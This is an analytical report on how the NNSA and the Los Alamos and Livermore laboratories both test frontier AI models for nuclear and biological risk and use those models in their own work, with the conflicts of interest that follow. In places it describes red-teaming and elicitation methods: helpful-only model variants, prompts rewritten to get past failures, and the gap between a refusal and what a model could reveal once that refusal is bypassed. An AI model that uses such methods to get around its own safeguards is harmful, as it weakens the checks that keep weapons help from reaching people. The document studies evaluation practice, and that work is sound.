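# Nuclear weapons laboratories as testers and users of frontier AI models

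## What the weapons laboratories do with AI models, and what makes a tester independent

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the semi-autonomous agency within the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to prevent nuclear proliferation. It oversees three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Lawrence Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as a second design laboratory. Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque, engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. The government owns all three, but contractors run them, so most of the scientists there are contractor employees rather than federal officials.

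The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Since then the laboratories have relied heavily on computer simulation to judge whether ageing warheads still work, so they have a continuing interest in anything that makes computing faster. The Department of Energy's page *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE* describes how "surrogate" models, which are quick approximations of slow simulations, speed up the study of the stockpile. The laboratories also use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which they get from commercial developers. Los Alamos runs such models on Venado, a supercomputer that handles classified work, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*. The Decoder reported that about 15,000 scientists at the three laboratories planned to use OpenAI's models on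 Venado.

The NNSA and its laboratories also help to judge whether frontier models are dangerous. Since 2024 the NNSA has tested Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks. These institutions therefore evaluate models from the same small group of developers whose models they use in their own work. Whether this matters depends on how much a test for nuclear risks relies on the tester's judgment, and on who else could do the testing.

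### Why some answers need a cleared judge

A nuclear risk evaluation tests whether a model gives meaningful help towards a nuclear weapon or a radiological one, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. If a model describes how to make a bomb component, a physicist who knows only the open literature can tell whether the description breaks the laws of physics, but usually not whether the component would work. That knowledge comes from decades of design work and test explosions, and US law keeps it secret as "restricted data", the legal category for information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. A weapons designer with a security clearance may well know the answer but is not allowed to tell the developer, because even saying that one step is wrong would reveal secret information.

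In the *o1 System Card* (December 2024), the safety document for its o1 model, OpenAI reported that its nuclear evaluations of the model had used no classified information or restricted data, so it could not assess certain steps in weapons development. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the Department of Energy. OpenAI still concluded that, as far as it could test, the released model could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

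xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same secrecy. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) contains the plain statement that the company does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, with two main reasons. Government agencies restrict the relevant information, so models are less likely to train on it and less likely to repeat it. Besides, monitoring and controls make the raw materials for a nuclear weapon hard to get, whatever a model knows.

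The point about materials is strong, since a chatbot cannot supply plutonium. It seems weaker for radiological devices, because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources every day, and weaker still for a state that already has the material but lacks the expertise. The point about information holds only if a model can do no more than repeat what it has read. A strong model might combine open physics into something the government keeps secret, and testing for that requires a clearance. xAI may be right that the risk is low, but nobody without a clearance is in a good position to check.

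In October 2024, President Biden told the Department of Energy to seek, within 120 days, the ability to test AI models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks, using restricted data where needed. Under his *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, the department was to act mainly through the NNSA.

### How a nuclear risk evaluation works

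OpenAI described its o1 tests in enough detail for an outsider to follow them. An NNSA evaluation presumably involves much the same steps, though their contents are secret. The tester has some discretion at each step.

OpenAI tested o1's nuclear knowledge with two sets of multiple-choice questions and a series of open-ended conversations. The first set had 222 nuclear engineering questions, weighted towards proliferation, on subjects such as enrichment, reactor physics and the theft of material. The second had 87 harder questions that call for expert or tacit knowledge, including some on dispersal devices and getting past radiation detectors. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote both sets. The released o1 scored 70% on the harder set. How worrying that score is depends on whether the questions cover the problems that would stall a real weapons effort, and an author limited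 to unclassified material must partly guess what those problems are. Weapons designers would have to guess less, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they had written an easy test or a hard one.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most that a model can do. For the conversations, OpenAI gave its experts a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a more laborious routine for the tests the company runs itself, in which staff give the model search and research tools, study its failures and rewrite the prompts to get past them. If testers stop too early, the low score looks the same as a lack of ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of something close to this in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He thought o1 scored so unreasonably badly on a large share of the risk tests that he would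 not take them seriously as assessments, and he doubted that OpenAI had run them on the version it released. His complaint was about the whole card, not specifically its nuclear part. But nuclear testing has a related difficulty, because the developer usually knows best how to get good work out of its model. A laboratory that wants a thorough test therefore has the awkward task of cooperating closely with the company whose product it is judging.

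Expertise matters most in grading. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team recruited nine experts in nuclear and radiological matters. They trained on the company's four risk grades (Low, Medium, High and Critical), took a 20-question quiz to confirm that they understood them, and then graded 42 conversations with the model. They initially graded four conversations High. OpenAI's rule sent anything graded High or above to further experts, who lowered all four, leaving 32 conversations at Low and 10 at Medium. OpenAI mentioned no comparable second reading for conversations first graded Low or Medium. Reserving scarce expert time for the alarming cases makes sense, but under such a rule a mistaken Low goes uncorrected, and review can only lower the overall result.

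A grade can affect a decision only once someone has set a threshold for acting on it. Setting one involves choosing whom to worry about and what baseline to use. Anthropic distinguishes help to people with a basic technical background from help to moderately resourced state programmes, and it measures success against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. The choice of baseline can determine the result by itself. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), expert testers found the model's nuclear answers generally accurate and actionable, but they found little that wasn't already on the web. Google measures uplift as the gain over the web, so it reported minimal uplift. Measured against what a person could do with a library and no search engine, the same answers would presumably have shown more.

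Companies also change their thresholds. An earlier Google model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the company's early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google then revised its framework, saying that the new version better fits real-world harm, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the warning level under the revised rules. The revision may well be an improvement, but a reader cannot tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from the new rules. A related problem is that a grade can reflect a model's safeguards as much as its ability. OpenAI gave o1 a final grade of Low, although ten conversations had reached Medium, because the released version refused the prompts in question. The grade holds only while the model keeps refusing them.

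The NNSA gives Anthropic only what the company calls "high-level metrics and guidance", and Anthropic publishes none of the results. The agency can hardly avoid withholding details, but Anthropic may be withholding more than it needs to. Google published a one-word rating from the outside testers who examined Gemini 3 Pro for nuclear and radiological risk ("moderate", the second-lowest of four grades), and it is not obvious that such a coarse rating from the NNSA would help a bomb-maker.

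When a developer changes a model, someone must decide whether the new version differs enough to need a new test. In November 2024, Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* that the NNSA had started with Claude 3 Sonnet and would go on to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot lasting until February, although Anthropic had unveiled the later model in June. Google ran its full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited extra tests on the final version, because it judged that the two did not differ materially. The decision is mostly up to the developer, which controls what the testers receive and when.

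### Independence, and the two ways of losing it

An evaluator is independent if it has no interests that could bias a test's design, verdict or reporting. Financial auditors distinguish between independence in fact and independence in appearance. A tester is independent in fact if no such interest influences its judgment, and independent in appearance if a well-informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect that one does. A conscientious scientist who badly wants to keep using a model may still grade it fairly, which would make her independent in fact but not in appearance.

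In most fields, outsiders have some way to check whether a tester is independent in fact, such as repeating the measurements or examining the accounts. In a classified nuclear test, they cannot see the questions, the model's answers or the grades, so they must judge independence mostly by appearance. If the arrangement looks compromised, a cleared tester has almost no evidence it can show a sceptic in reply.

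Developers tend to use "independent" more loosely. Google calls its external testing independent because the outside groups define their own methods, which does protect against the company dictating how its models are tested. But Google also chooses the groups, so a tester that hopes to be invited back has an interest in keeping the company's goodwill, even if it chooses its own methods.

Self-review, or judging a product one helped to build, is a different weakness that can arise without money or ambition. In a post on its nuclear safeguards, Anthropic described how the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, Anthropic turned the list into a classifier (an AI system that labels conversations, here as worrying or harmless on nuclear matters), and the NNSA then confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. It is hard to see who else could have done either of the NNSA's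 jobs with the same authority. But if the agency's experts overlooked a danger when they drew up the list, they would probably overlook it again when they checked the labels.

The more familiar way to lose independence is through leniency. If a laboratory's scientists rely on a model, or its parent agency has announced a partnership with the developer, a bad result for the model is also bad for the laboratory. Without falsifying anything, a team can stop its elicitation a day early, give a borderline answer the lower grade, or put off a retest until the next budget year. The developer also has reasons to want a mild verdict. Axios noted in 2024 that AI companies were racing to win government contracts, and a clean result from the nuclear weapons agency presumably helps a sale.

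The risk that testers will be too harsh gets less attention than the risk that they will be too lenient. The NNSA is part of the government, and an administration in a dispute with a developer might welcome an alarming finding about that developer's models. The testers depend on the same administration for their budget and orders, and they can use their discretion to ask harder questions, lower the threshold for concern, or schedule a retest at an inconvenient time. Even without a dispute, officials have some incentive to be harsh, because they are more likely to be held responsible for clearing a dangerous model than for raising a needless alarm.

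The two pressures seem unlikely to cancel out. If a laboratory were always too lenient, readers could learn to discount its verdicts. But no fixed correction works if the bias depends on how well the government and a particular company are getting along that year, and the evidence stays secret.

There is a serious argument for letting the laboratories both use and test AI models. Scientists who use a model every day learn what it does well and how to get it to do those things, and elicitation requires that skill. A tester who avoided using the models to stay independent would probably run worse tests. The laboratories also have no obvious replacement, because restricted data is held by the NNSA, its laboratories and a few other parts of the government. The realistic choice may therefore be between an expert tester with conflicting interests and a more independent one who cannot tell whether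 the answers are right. The argument is stronger for letting testers use the models than for letting the people who want to buy them oversee the tests.

The NNSA's internal divisions help keep those people apart. Wendin Smith, an NNSA associate administrator and deputy under secretary for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke for the Claude tests in the Axios report. Maintaining the warheads is a separate mission of the agency. An official whose job is to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists has no evident reason to test a model less strictly because it speeds up warhead simulations.

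The separation probably protects testers' independence at headquarters, but less so at the laboratories. The counterterrorism and weapons missions both draw on Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and Anthropic credits the Energy Department's national laboratories alongside the NNSA for the work on its classifier. The people best able to judge whether a weapon design would work generally learned to do so in the weapons programme. They may report to the counterterrorism side during a test, but they go back to colleagues, managers and computers that belong to the laboratory as a whole. Both sides of the NNSA also answer to a single administrator. The separation would protect independence better if the graders, as well as the officials who commission them, had no stake in the laboratory's own use of AI.

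### Which developers report NNSA testing

Public documents show that the NNSA has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. Anthropic wrote in its Claude Opus 4 system card that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations itself and relies on a formal partnership with the agency. It dated the partnership from February 2024, but Axios and a later Anthropic post put the start in April. The table of contents in the Claude Opus 4.6 card still has a heading for CBRN risks as a group. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists only chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment as areas of formal risk evaluation. The omission of nuclear weapons from a summary is weak evidence about what the NNSA was doing at the time.

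Google identifies whoever ran the outside radiological and nuclear tests on Gemini 3 Pro only as "third party evaluator(s)", which could mean a government laboratory or a private consultancy. Mowshowitz, commenting on a Gemini release, saw no reason to withhold the names of external testers and hoped they were reputable. The names matter for judging independence because readers cannot check an unidentified organization for conflicts of interest.

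xAI appears to have kept to its position of 2025. The CBRN section of xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results for biology and chemistry alone, and the outside evaluators it mentions, again without names, examined the model's refusals with a focus on catastrophic risk. In the overview of its card for the later Grok 4.6, xAI listed tests of biological ability but placed CBRN weapons under refusals. A refusal test shows whether a model declines to answer, which is a different matter from what it could tell someone who got past the refusal. Meta, for its part, stated in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) that the model had gone through evaluation under the company's own scaling framework, a description that settles nothing either way about the NNSA.

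OpenAI ran the nuclear tests in the o1 system card itself, using experts it recruited and questions from an academic. Its documented testing with a weapons laboratory, Los Alamos, is biological.

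## Los Alamos and OpenAI: from testing models to running them on a classified supercomputer

The biological testing began in July 2024, when OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of whether an AI model helps people do practical laboratory work. OpenAI had already run a written test of biological risk with 100 participants. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, access to GPT-4 made them at most slightly more accurate than internet access alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. But someone can describe a procedure correctly and still fail to carry it out. OpenAI (2024) gave the example of mass spectrometry, which is easy to recommend but much harder to perform on real samples.

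In the planned study, experts and novices would carry out harmless standard tasks that resemble steps in more dangerous work, with help from GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested transformation (putting foreign genetic material into an organism), growing cells, and separating them in a centrifuge. GPT-4o could take in speech and images, so a novice could point a camera at unfamiliar equipment and ask what to do. A new AI risk assessment group at Los Alamos was to lead the laboratory's side. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) linked the study to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, and to an executive order under which the Energy Department's laboratories were to help evaluate frontier models.

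### What the biological study found

The results came out 17 months later, from a smaller and rather different experiment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five only the internet. Each had to insert a loop of DNA carrying the gene for proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to make the protein, and prepare a sample for mass spectrometry. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

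On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished, and mass spectrometry confirmed proinsulin for three people with o1 and two without. These numbers are too small to show much. If o1 had made no difference, at least three of the four first-attempt finishers would still have been in the o1 group about a quarter of the time by chance. Romero-Severson and colleagues called the study a pilot and claimed only that its results were consistent with the model improving people's skills.

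The team acknowledged other weaknesses in the experiment. When participants got stuck, an expert helped them, sometimes by helping to write another prompt, so the results don't show what novices could do alone. The task was also too easy without AI for the experiment to show much difference between people who had it and people who didn't. The team had dropped GPT-4o's camera and voice features after early volunteers found them distracting and the model repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The published comparison had no expert group.

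A much larger trial deserves more weight on the general question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) followed 153 novices for eight weeks as they attempted five laboratory tasks that together model a way of producing viruses from copies of their genes. They worked without human guidance and could try each task as often as they liked. One group had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other had only the internet. The models did not significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the tasks, but they modestly improved intermediate progress. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also covers a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. Current models may therefore help novices least with laboratory work. If nuclear work follows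 the same pattern, help with design calculations would be more worrying than help with handling materials, and calculation is closer to what the weapons laboratories want from these models.

Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research budget, which is better for the study's independence than payment from OpenAI would have been. OpenAI provided free access to the models, and two of its employees gave technical assistance. Nick Generous, one of the four authors, helped conceive the study and obtained its funding. By publication, he worked in the laboratory's National Security AI Office, whose director had publicly welcomed the arrival of OpenAI's models on a Los Alamos supercomputer. The authors disclosed the free access and declared no other conflicts.

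Nothing in the paper suggests that any of this influenced the findings, and it is hard to say in which direction it would have pushed them. Evidence that o1 can make a novice competent in biology would worry someone assessing weapons risks but appeal to someone who wants a research assistant. In its July 2025 summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*, Los Alamos National Laboratory stated without qualification that the findings showed ways AI can improve novices' skills for both beneficial and malicious work. The paper that followed in December was more cautious.

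The delay limited the study's usefulness as a safety test. OpenAI had released o1 a year before the paper appeared, and Los Alamos had long since installed a newer model for its own work. OpenAI may have seen preliminary results, but outsiders had no findings to examine before either decision. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that laboratory studies of this kind take weeks to months, so nobody can run one for every new model.

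### From trying the models to installing them

The weapons laboratories began using OpenAI's technology before they announced any testing of it. According to Sandia Lab News, in May 2024 Sandia became the first site in the nuclear weapons complex to give its employees a private version of ChatGPT, which they could use for sensitive but unclassified questions.

Los Alamos staff described evaluating and using OpenAI's models as parts of the same project from the start. In Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch*, Generous said the partnership was about learning how to evaluate OpenAI's technology, use it in the laboratory and reduce the risk. He expected it to help him write code and summarise papers. At that point OpenAI's models were not going to run on Venado, the laboratory's new supercomputer, and there was no timetable for putting classified information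 on it. Jim Lujan, who managed the supercomputing programme, thought OpenAI might still have a role in classified work elsewhere.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first "reasoning" model, on 12 September 2024. Members of the laboratory were at a research meeting at the University of Michigan that day and dropped part of their agenda to discuss it. Almost twenty researchers then each chose a technical problem and had five and a half days to work on it with the model. *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* (Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the results for 16 problems. Most participants thought the model reasoned about as well as a master's or doctoral student working as an assistant, though they generally found its ideas only modestly original. A project on the geometry of colour took two days instead of the expected two weeks,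 but in a control theory project the model made critical errors and could not correct them.

All but one of the researchers said that access to such tools was essential or important for them and their teams. They were asked to take into account the improvements they expected over the next few years, so their answers partly reflected hopes for future tools. Pruet and colleagues also said that the study was not meant to be rigorous. Still, within a week, a group of scientists from a future customer had decided that they wanted to keep using the product.

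Visits followed in both directions that autumn, and on 30 January 2025 the two sides announced an agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) said the company would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related model on Venado, for researchers at all three weapons laboratories to share. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that Venado would move to a classified network. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), OpenAI presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the Trump administration, which had taken office ten days earlier.

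### The terms, as far as they are public

Most of the uses OpenAI listed were civilian or defensive, such as treating disease, protecting the power grid and detecting biological and cyber threats. It described the laboratories' nuclear work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" for that work, along with advice on AI safety from company researchers with security clearances. It did not say which uses it would refuse, whether its objection would be final, or what would happen if the laboratory went ahead anyway.

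OpenAI also described the biological project as a successful collaboration on the risk that advanced models could help someone create bioweapons, although its results would not be published for almost another year. Testing had thus helped establish the relationship that brought the models into the laboratory, and OpenAI expected the new arrangement to lead to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

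Under this arrangement, Los Alamos studies whether OpenAI's models are dangerous, and OpenAI reviews what the weapons laboratories do with them. Los Alamos could make OpenAI's work harder by publishing an alarming result, and OpenAI could do the same to the laboratory by objecting to a project or being slow to provide the next model. Both therefore have a reason to stay on good terms, even if neither makes a threat.

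The cleared OpenAI researchers might also help laboratories that test models. OpenAI could not assess some steps of weapons development in its own tests of o1 because those steps involved secret information. If a weapons scientist noticed that a model had worked out one of those secrets, the scientist could tell a cleared employee with the right permissions, who could take the problem seriously without the laboratory having to publish anything. But OpenAI described these researchers as giving safety advice to the laboratories and did not mention them receiving findings from them.

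OpenAI continued to present testing and use together. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* lists the biological project, the o1-preview report, the visits and the Venado agreement in a single chronology. The last entry is a one-day event in February 2025, where about 1,500 scientists from nine national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore, tried OpenAI's models on their own problems. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* announced a memorandum of understanding with the department and said that the scientists' structured feedback would inform the company's future systems. This is a mild form of self-review, since colleagues of the people who test OpenAI's models are also helping to improve them. A standing arrangement for feedback could compromise the testers' independence, though one scientist's comments at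 such an event would hardly do so.

Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos gave a price or described the form of the contract in its announcement, and neither detail appears to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the laboratory bought the model, received it cheaply or free, or offered its scientists' expertise in return. A free model would probably create a stronger sense of obligation than one bought in open competition. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military's wish for an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates" came to light only through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. A similar suit might reveal the terms of the Los Alamos agreement.

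On the day of the announcement, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* accused OpenAI of "cozying up to the government" and remarked drily that Los Alamos must have been impressed with the company's models. The laboratory had told Gizmodo the previous summer that its biological pilot would show both how AI could help science and whether it would enable someone with bad intentions. When the agreement was announced, nobody outside could see how the model had done on either question. Gizmodo's remark relies on the natural assumption that the laboratory had tested the models and become a satisfied customer, but Gizmodo did not ask whether the laboratory could still judge them fairly.

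### What runs on Venado

The o3 model arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory for Vox the following January, reported in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative came with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The laboratory needed its own copy because Venado has no connection to the wider internet.

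Venado had spent its first year on unclassified science, including work on materials, DNA and energy grids. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on the machine, which it said had moved to a secure network earlier that year. Vox dated the move to August. One planned use was studying how the plutonium in old warheads changes over the decades, which scientists need to understand in the absence of test explosions. Another was ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats, so safety research and weapons research were to share the machine and the model.

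Teresa Robbins, then the NNSA's acting administrator, said in the launch statement that the partnership would help all three laboratories with their most pressing national security problems. The officials who commission the agency's AI tests could still report a dangerous result about an OpenAI model, but to someone who had publicly praised the partnership.

By the time of Keating's visit, Mike Lang, who had become director of the National Security AI Office, was considering uses of AI beyond checking old weapons. He suggested that applying AI to classified data might help the laboratory find a high explosive less likely to go off by accident, or make weapon components cheaper to manufacture. A safer explosive would fit OpenAI's description of the laboratories' nuclear work reasonably well, but it is harder to see how cheaper components would reduce the risk of nuclear war. OpenAI has not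 said publicly whether its review of use cases considered either.

The last model publicly identified on Venado appears to be o3, though the Department of Energy called it only an "o-series" model in its version of the launch statement. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, that agencies could get the newer GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, a cloud service with federal security authorization, but this does not show that they run on Venado. The laboratory may have installed something newer without announcing it. If it hasn't, its weapons scientists are doing their classified work with a model well over a year old.

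Moving Venado to a classified network cut off some of the open research on it. According to Vox, this is a large part of the reason Los Alamos is getting two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. NNSA (2026) named Hewlett Packard Enterprise as the builder, with Nvidia supplying the underlying technology.

### Why dependence matters for a tester

Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high performance computing, told Vox that demand for the model was overwhelming from the beginning. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said.

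If a team at Los Alamos found that OpenAI's next model could supply a secret step in the design of a nuclear bomb, OpenAI might delay the release or train the model to avoid the subject. A delay would leave the laboratory's own scientists waiting for an upgrade, and a model trained to avoid nuclear weapons would be less useful to people who work on them. The testers could feel pressure to soften their findings even if nobody asked them to, because they would know that colleagues wanted the model and might want it themselves.

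The evidence of dependence is thin, though. Grider's remark is one manager's impression, and the laboratory has not published figures showing how much its staff use the model or what they would do without it. A laboratory can also rely on AI without relying on OpenAI. Livermore uses Anthropic's Claude, and a laboratory with several suppliers has less to fear from offending any one of them. Los Alamos has its own copy of o3 on a closed network, so OpenAI presumably can't switch it off remotely after a disagreement, and the laboratory depends on the company mainly for the next model.

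The agency's leadership nevertheless feels some pressure to keep up. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, argued in 2026 that private investment in AI had outgrown the government's. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, he said the government could no longer set the pace or the terms, and that procurement cycles of five to seven years had become too slow. This view might make the agency reluctant to delay a product with a long safety test. The agency might also decide that it needs stronger safeguards because it can't control the pace.

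Keating found little worry at Los Alamos about AI causing a catastrophe by itself. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office, said that he had no estimate of the probability of AI doom and had never had a conversation about it there. This has limited relevance to testing models for nuclear risks, because a scientist can think an AI takeover is far-fetched and still be strict about whether a chatbot would help a terrorist. A strong belief in AI's benefits seems more likely to affect a borderline judgment. Jason Pruet, Lang's predecessor, said in *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025) that he had stopped thinking of AI as just a tool and now saw it as a fundamental change in how scientists work. He may well be right, but an office with that outlook would find it awkward to conclude that a model was too dangerous to release.

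### Whether using a model makes for better testing

The best reply to the worry about dependence is that daily use reveals things a formal evaluation misses. Such an evaluation is usually short, and its questions are set in advance. Scientists who use a model every day bring it problems that no examiner would have thought of, and they can keep questioning it when its first answer fails. Their own work also depends on the answers, so they have a reason to notice mistakes.

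The o1-preview study includes an example from criticality safety, the work of preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions. A researcher wanted a statistical justification for a method of setting safety limits. The model did not find one by itself, but one of its earlier answers contained equations close enough to the target formula for the researcher to guess the connection. The model then showed almost instantly that the guess was right. A test that graded only the model's own answers would probably have recorded a failure, even though the researcher and the model succeeded together. An expert working with a model is closer to the threat from a state weapons programme, which would have its own competent scientists.

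Users can also notice changes between models quickly. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short on a probability problem even with substantial hints, while o1-preview solved it on the first attempt. Pruet and colleagues published their report about a month after o1-preview's release, long before the biological study could produce results. Ordinary research also produced a finding about safety. One participant who was designing a protein reported that o1-preview was better than its predecessor at security screening.

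The argument is even stronger on a classified machine, where weapons scientists can lawfully include secret information in their questions. If a model worked out a secret from unclassified physics, these scientists would probably be among the first to notice.

But everyday use is a poor measure of how much a model would help someone else. The experts already know much of what a would-be bomb-maker would need to ask, so they may not notice how valuable an answer would be to someone who doesn't. Everyday use also has no comparison group, which even the tiny biological pilot had. And people can value a model highly without judging it accurately: in the o1-preview study, almost everyone rated access as important, including researchers whose projects had gone badly.

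What staff learn on Venado may also be out of date. If the machine still runs o3, its users are becoming experts on a model that OpenAI has replaced, while the difficult decisions concern newer ones. OpenAI also hasn't said whether the Venado version refuses dangerous questions as its public models do. If it does, staff will sometimes get a refusal where a tester with an unrestricted version would get an answer.

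The reply also depends on knowledge gained in use reaching the people who judge risk. There is some evidence that this can happen with unclassified work. Los Alamos published the o1-preview report, and OpenAI included it in a list of their joint work, although the report was mostly about productivity. Feedback from the February 2025 event went to OpenAI for developing its systems, which is not the same as sending it to a risk assessor. Romero-Severson and colleagues made a more useful proposal: run large laboratory studies to find exactly where a model helps people, then turn those points into tests that are cheap to repeat on later models. However, their recommendation was for biology, and they did not report that anyone had adopted it.

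OpenAI, Los Alamos and the NNSA do not appear to have described how people using o3 for classified work can report its answers to those who assess nuclear risks. A secret procedure may exist, since laboratories that handle restricted data must have somewhere to report a suspected leak. But a scientist may not think of a surprisingly good answer as a leak, especially if it helped with her work. The NNSA could say whether it has a procedure for reporting such answers and how often testers review the reports, without revealing their contents.

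Los Alamos could get part of the benefit with less dependence by giving a separate testing group its own copy of each new model and real weapons problems to test it on. The group would probably discover less than the whole laboratory does, because fewer people would be trying fewer kinds of problems. But its members could report a dangerous result without putting their own research tools at risk, though they would still have colleagues waiting for the upgrade.

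## NNSA, Livermore and Anthropic: nuclear testing, laboratory-wide use and the 2026 order to stop

The testing of Anthropic's Claude and some of its use concern nuclear weapons. The published tests of OpenAI's models at Los Alamos concern biology, although the laboratory uses o3 partly for weapons work. The NNSA had been testing Claude for more than a year when Lawrence Livermore extended access to its whole staff in July 2025, and Anthropic listed nuclear deterrence among the uses. In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon threatened both the NNSA's testing and Livermore's use of the model.

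### How the testing and the use grew together

NNSA staff spent about a year "red teaming" Claude, attacking it as an adversary would to find its weaknesses, before the agency and Anthropic started designing safeguards together. Anthropic said the red teaming took place in a secure environment. The company was also looking for government customers at the time. The week before Axios revealed the tests in November 2024, Anthropic launched a partnership with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a data company with many defence customers, to make Claude available to government agencies.

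Livermore had run a pilot with Claude by mid-2025, and about 3,200 of its scientists and operational staff had tried the model at an innovation day in March. On 9 July, Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise use* (2025) announced that the whole laboratory, about 10,000 people, would get access to Claude for Enterprise, the company's subscription product for organizations. Los Alamos has its own copy of o3, but Livermore presumably depends on Anthropic or a cloud provider to keep Claude running.

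Most of the uses Anthropic described have little to do with warheads. They include fusion research, 3D printing, faster scientific code, and the analysis of data from a centre that tracks radioactive, chemical and biological releases into the air. But Anthropic also mentioned nuclear deterrence twice in the announcement and suggested that staff could use Claude to analyse nuclear simulations. It did not explain what Claude would do for deterrence, which at a weapons laboratory could cover anything from budget paperwork to the physics of an explosion. It also referred to teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects", but did not make clear whether Claude would handle secret data.

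| Date | Testing and safeguards | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The NNSA starts testing Claude for nuclear proliferation risks | |
| November 2024 | The NNSA is running a pilot on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, due to end in February | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services have begun offering Claude to government agencies |
| March 2025 | | About 3,200 Livermore staff try Claude at an innovation day |
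| About April 2025 | After a year of red teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic begin designing safeguards | |
| 9 July 2025 | | Anthropic announces access for all of Livermore's roughly 10,000 staff |
| 21 August 2025 | Anthropic announces a nuclear classifier, already running on part of Claude's traffic | |
| February 2026 | The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on nuclear and radiological risks | On 27 February the president orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |

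NNSA's tests came first, so Livermore's reliance on Claude can hardly have influenced the earliest results. If anything, those results could have influenced Livermore's decision, because an alarming one would have made it awkward for an NNSA laboratory to adopt the model. From July 2025, NNSA was testing a product that one of its own laboratories had given to all its staff.

It is less clear whether the same people both tested and used the models. Anthropic thanks "DOE national laboratories" for their work on the classifier without naming them, and neither the company nor the NNSA appears to have said whether Livermore scientists took part in the red teaming. It is therefore documented that the NNSA and its laboratories, as a group, both tested and used the models, but only probable that Livermore itself did both.

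The testing may have had a second purpose. Anthropic describes the partnership as an assessment of proliferation risk, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) described it as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. If Axios was right, the testers were partly helping to clear a product for government use, which gave them some reason to hope it would pass. But Axios may have been loosely paraphrasing the fact that the NNSA did its testing inside a secure environment.

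### A safeguard that the NNSA helped to build and then checked

The classifier came six weeks after the Livermore announcement. Anthropic built it from a list of warning signs that the NNSA had based on its red teaming and kept at a secrecy level that let Anthropic's staff read it. The classifier is meant to separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

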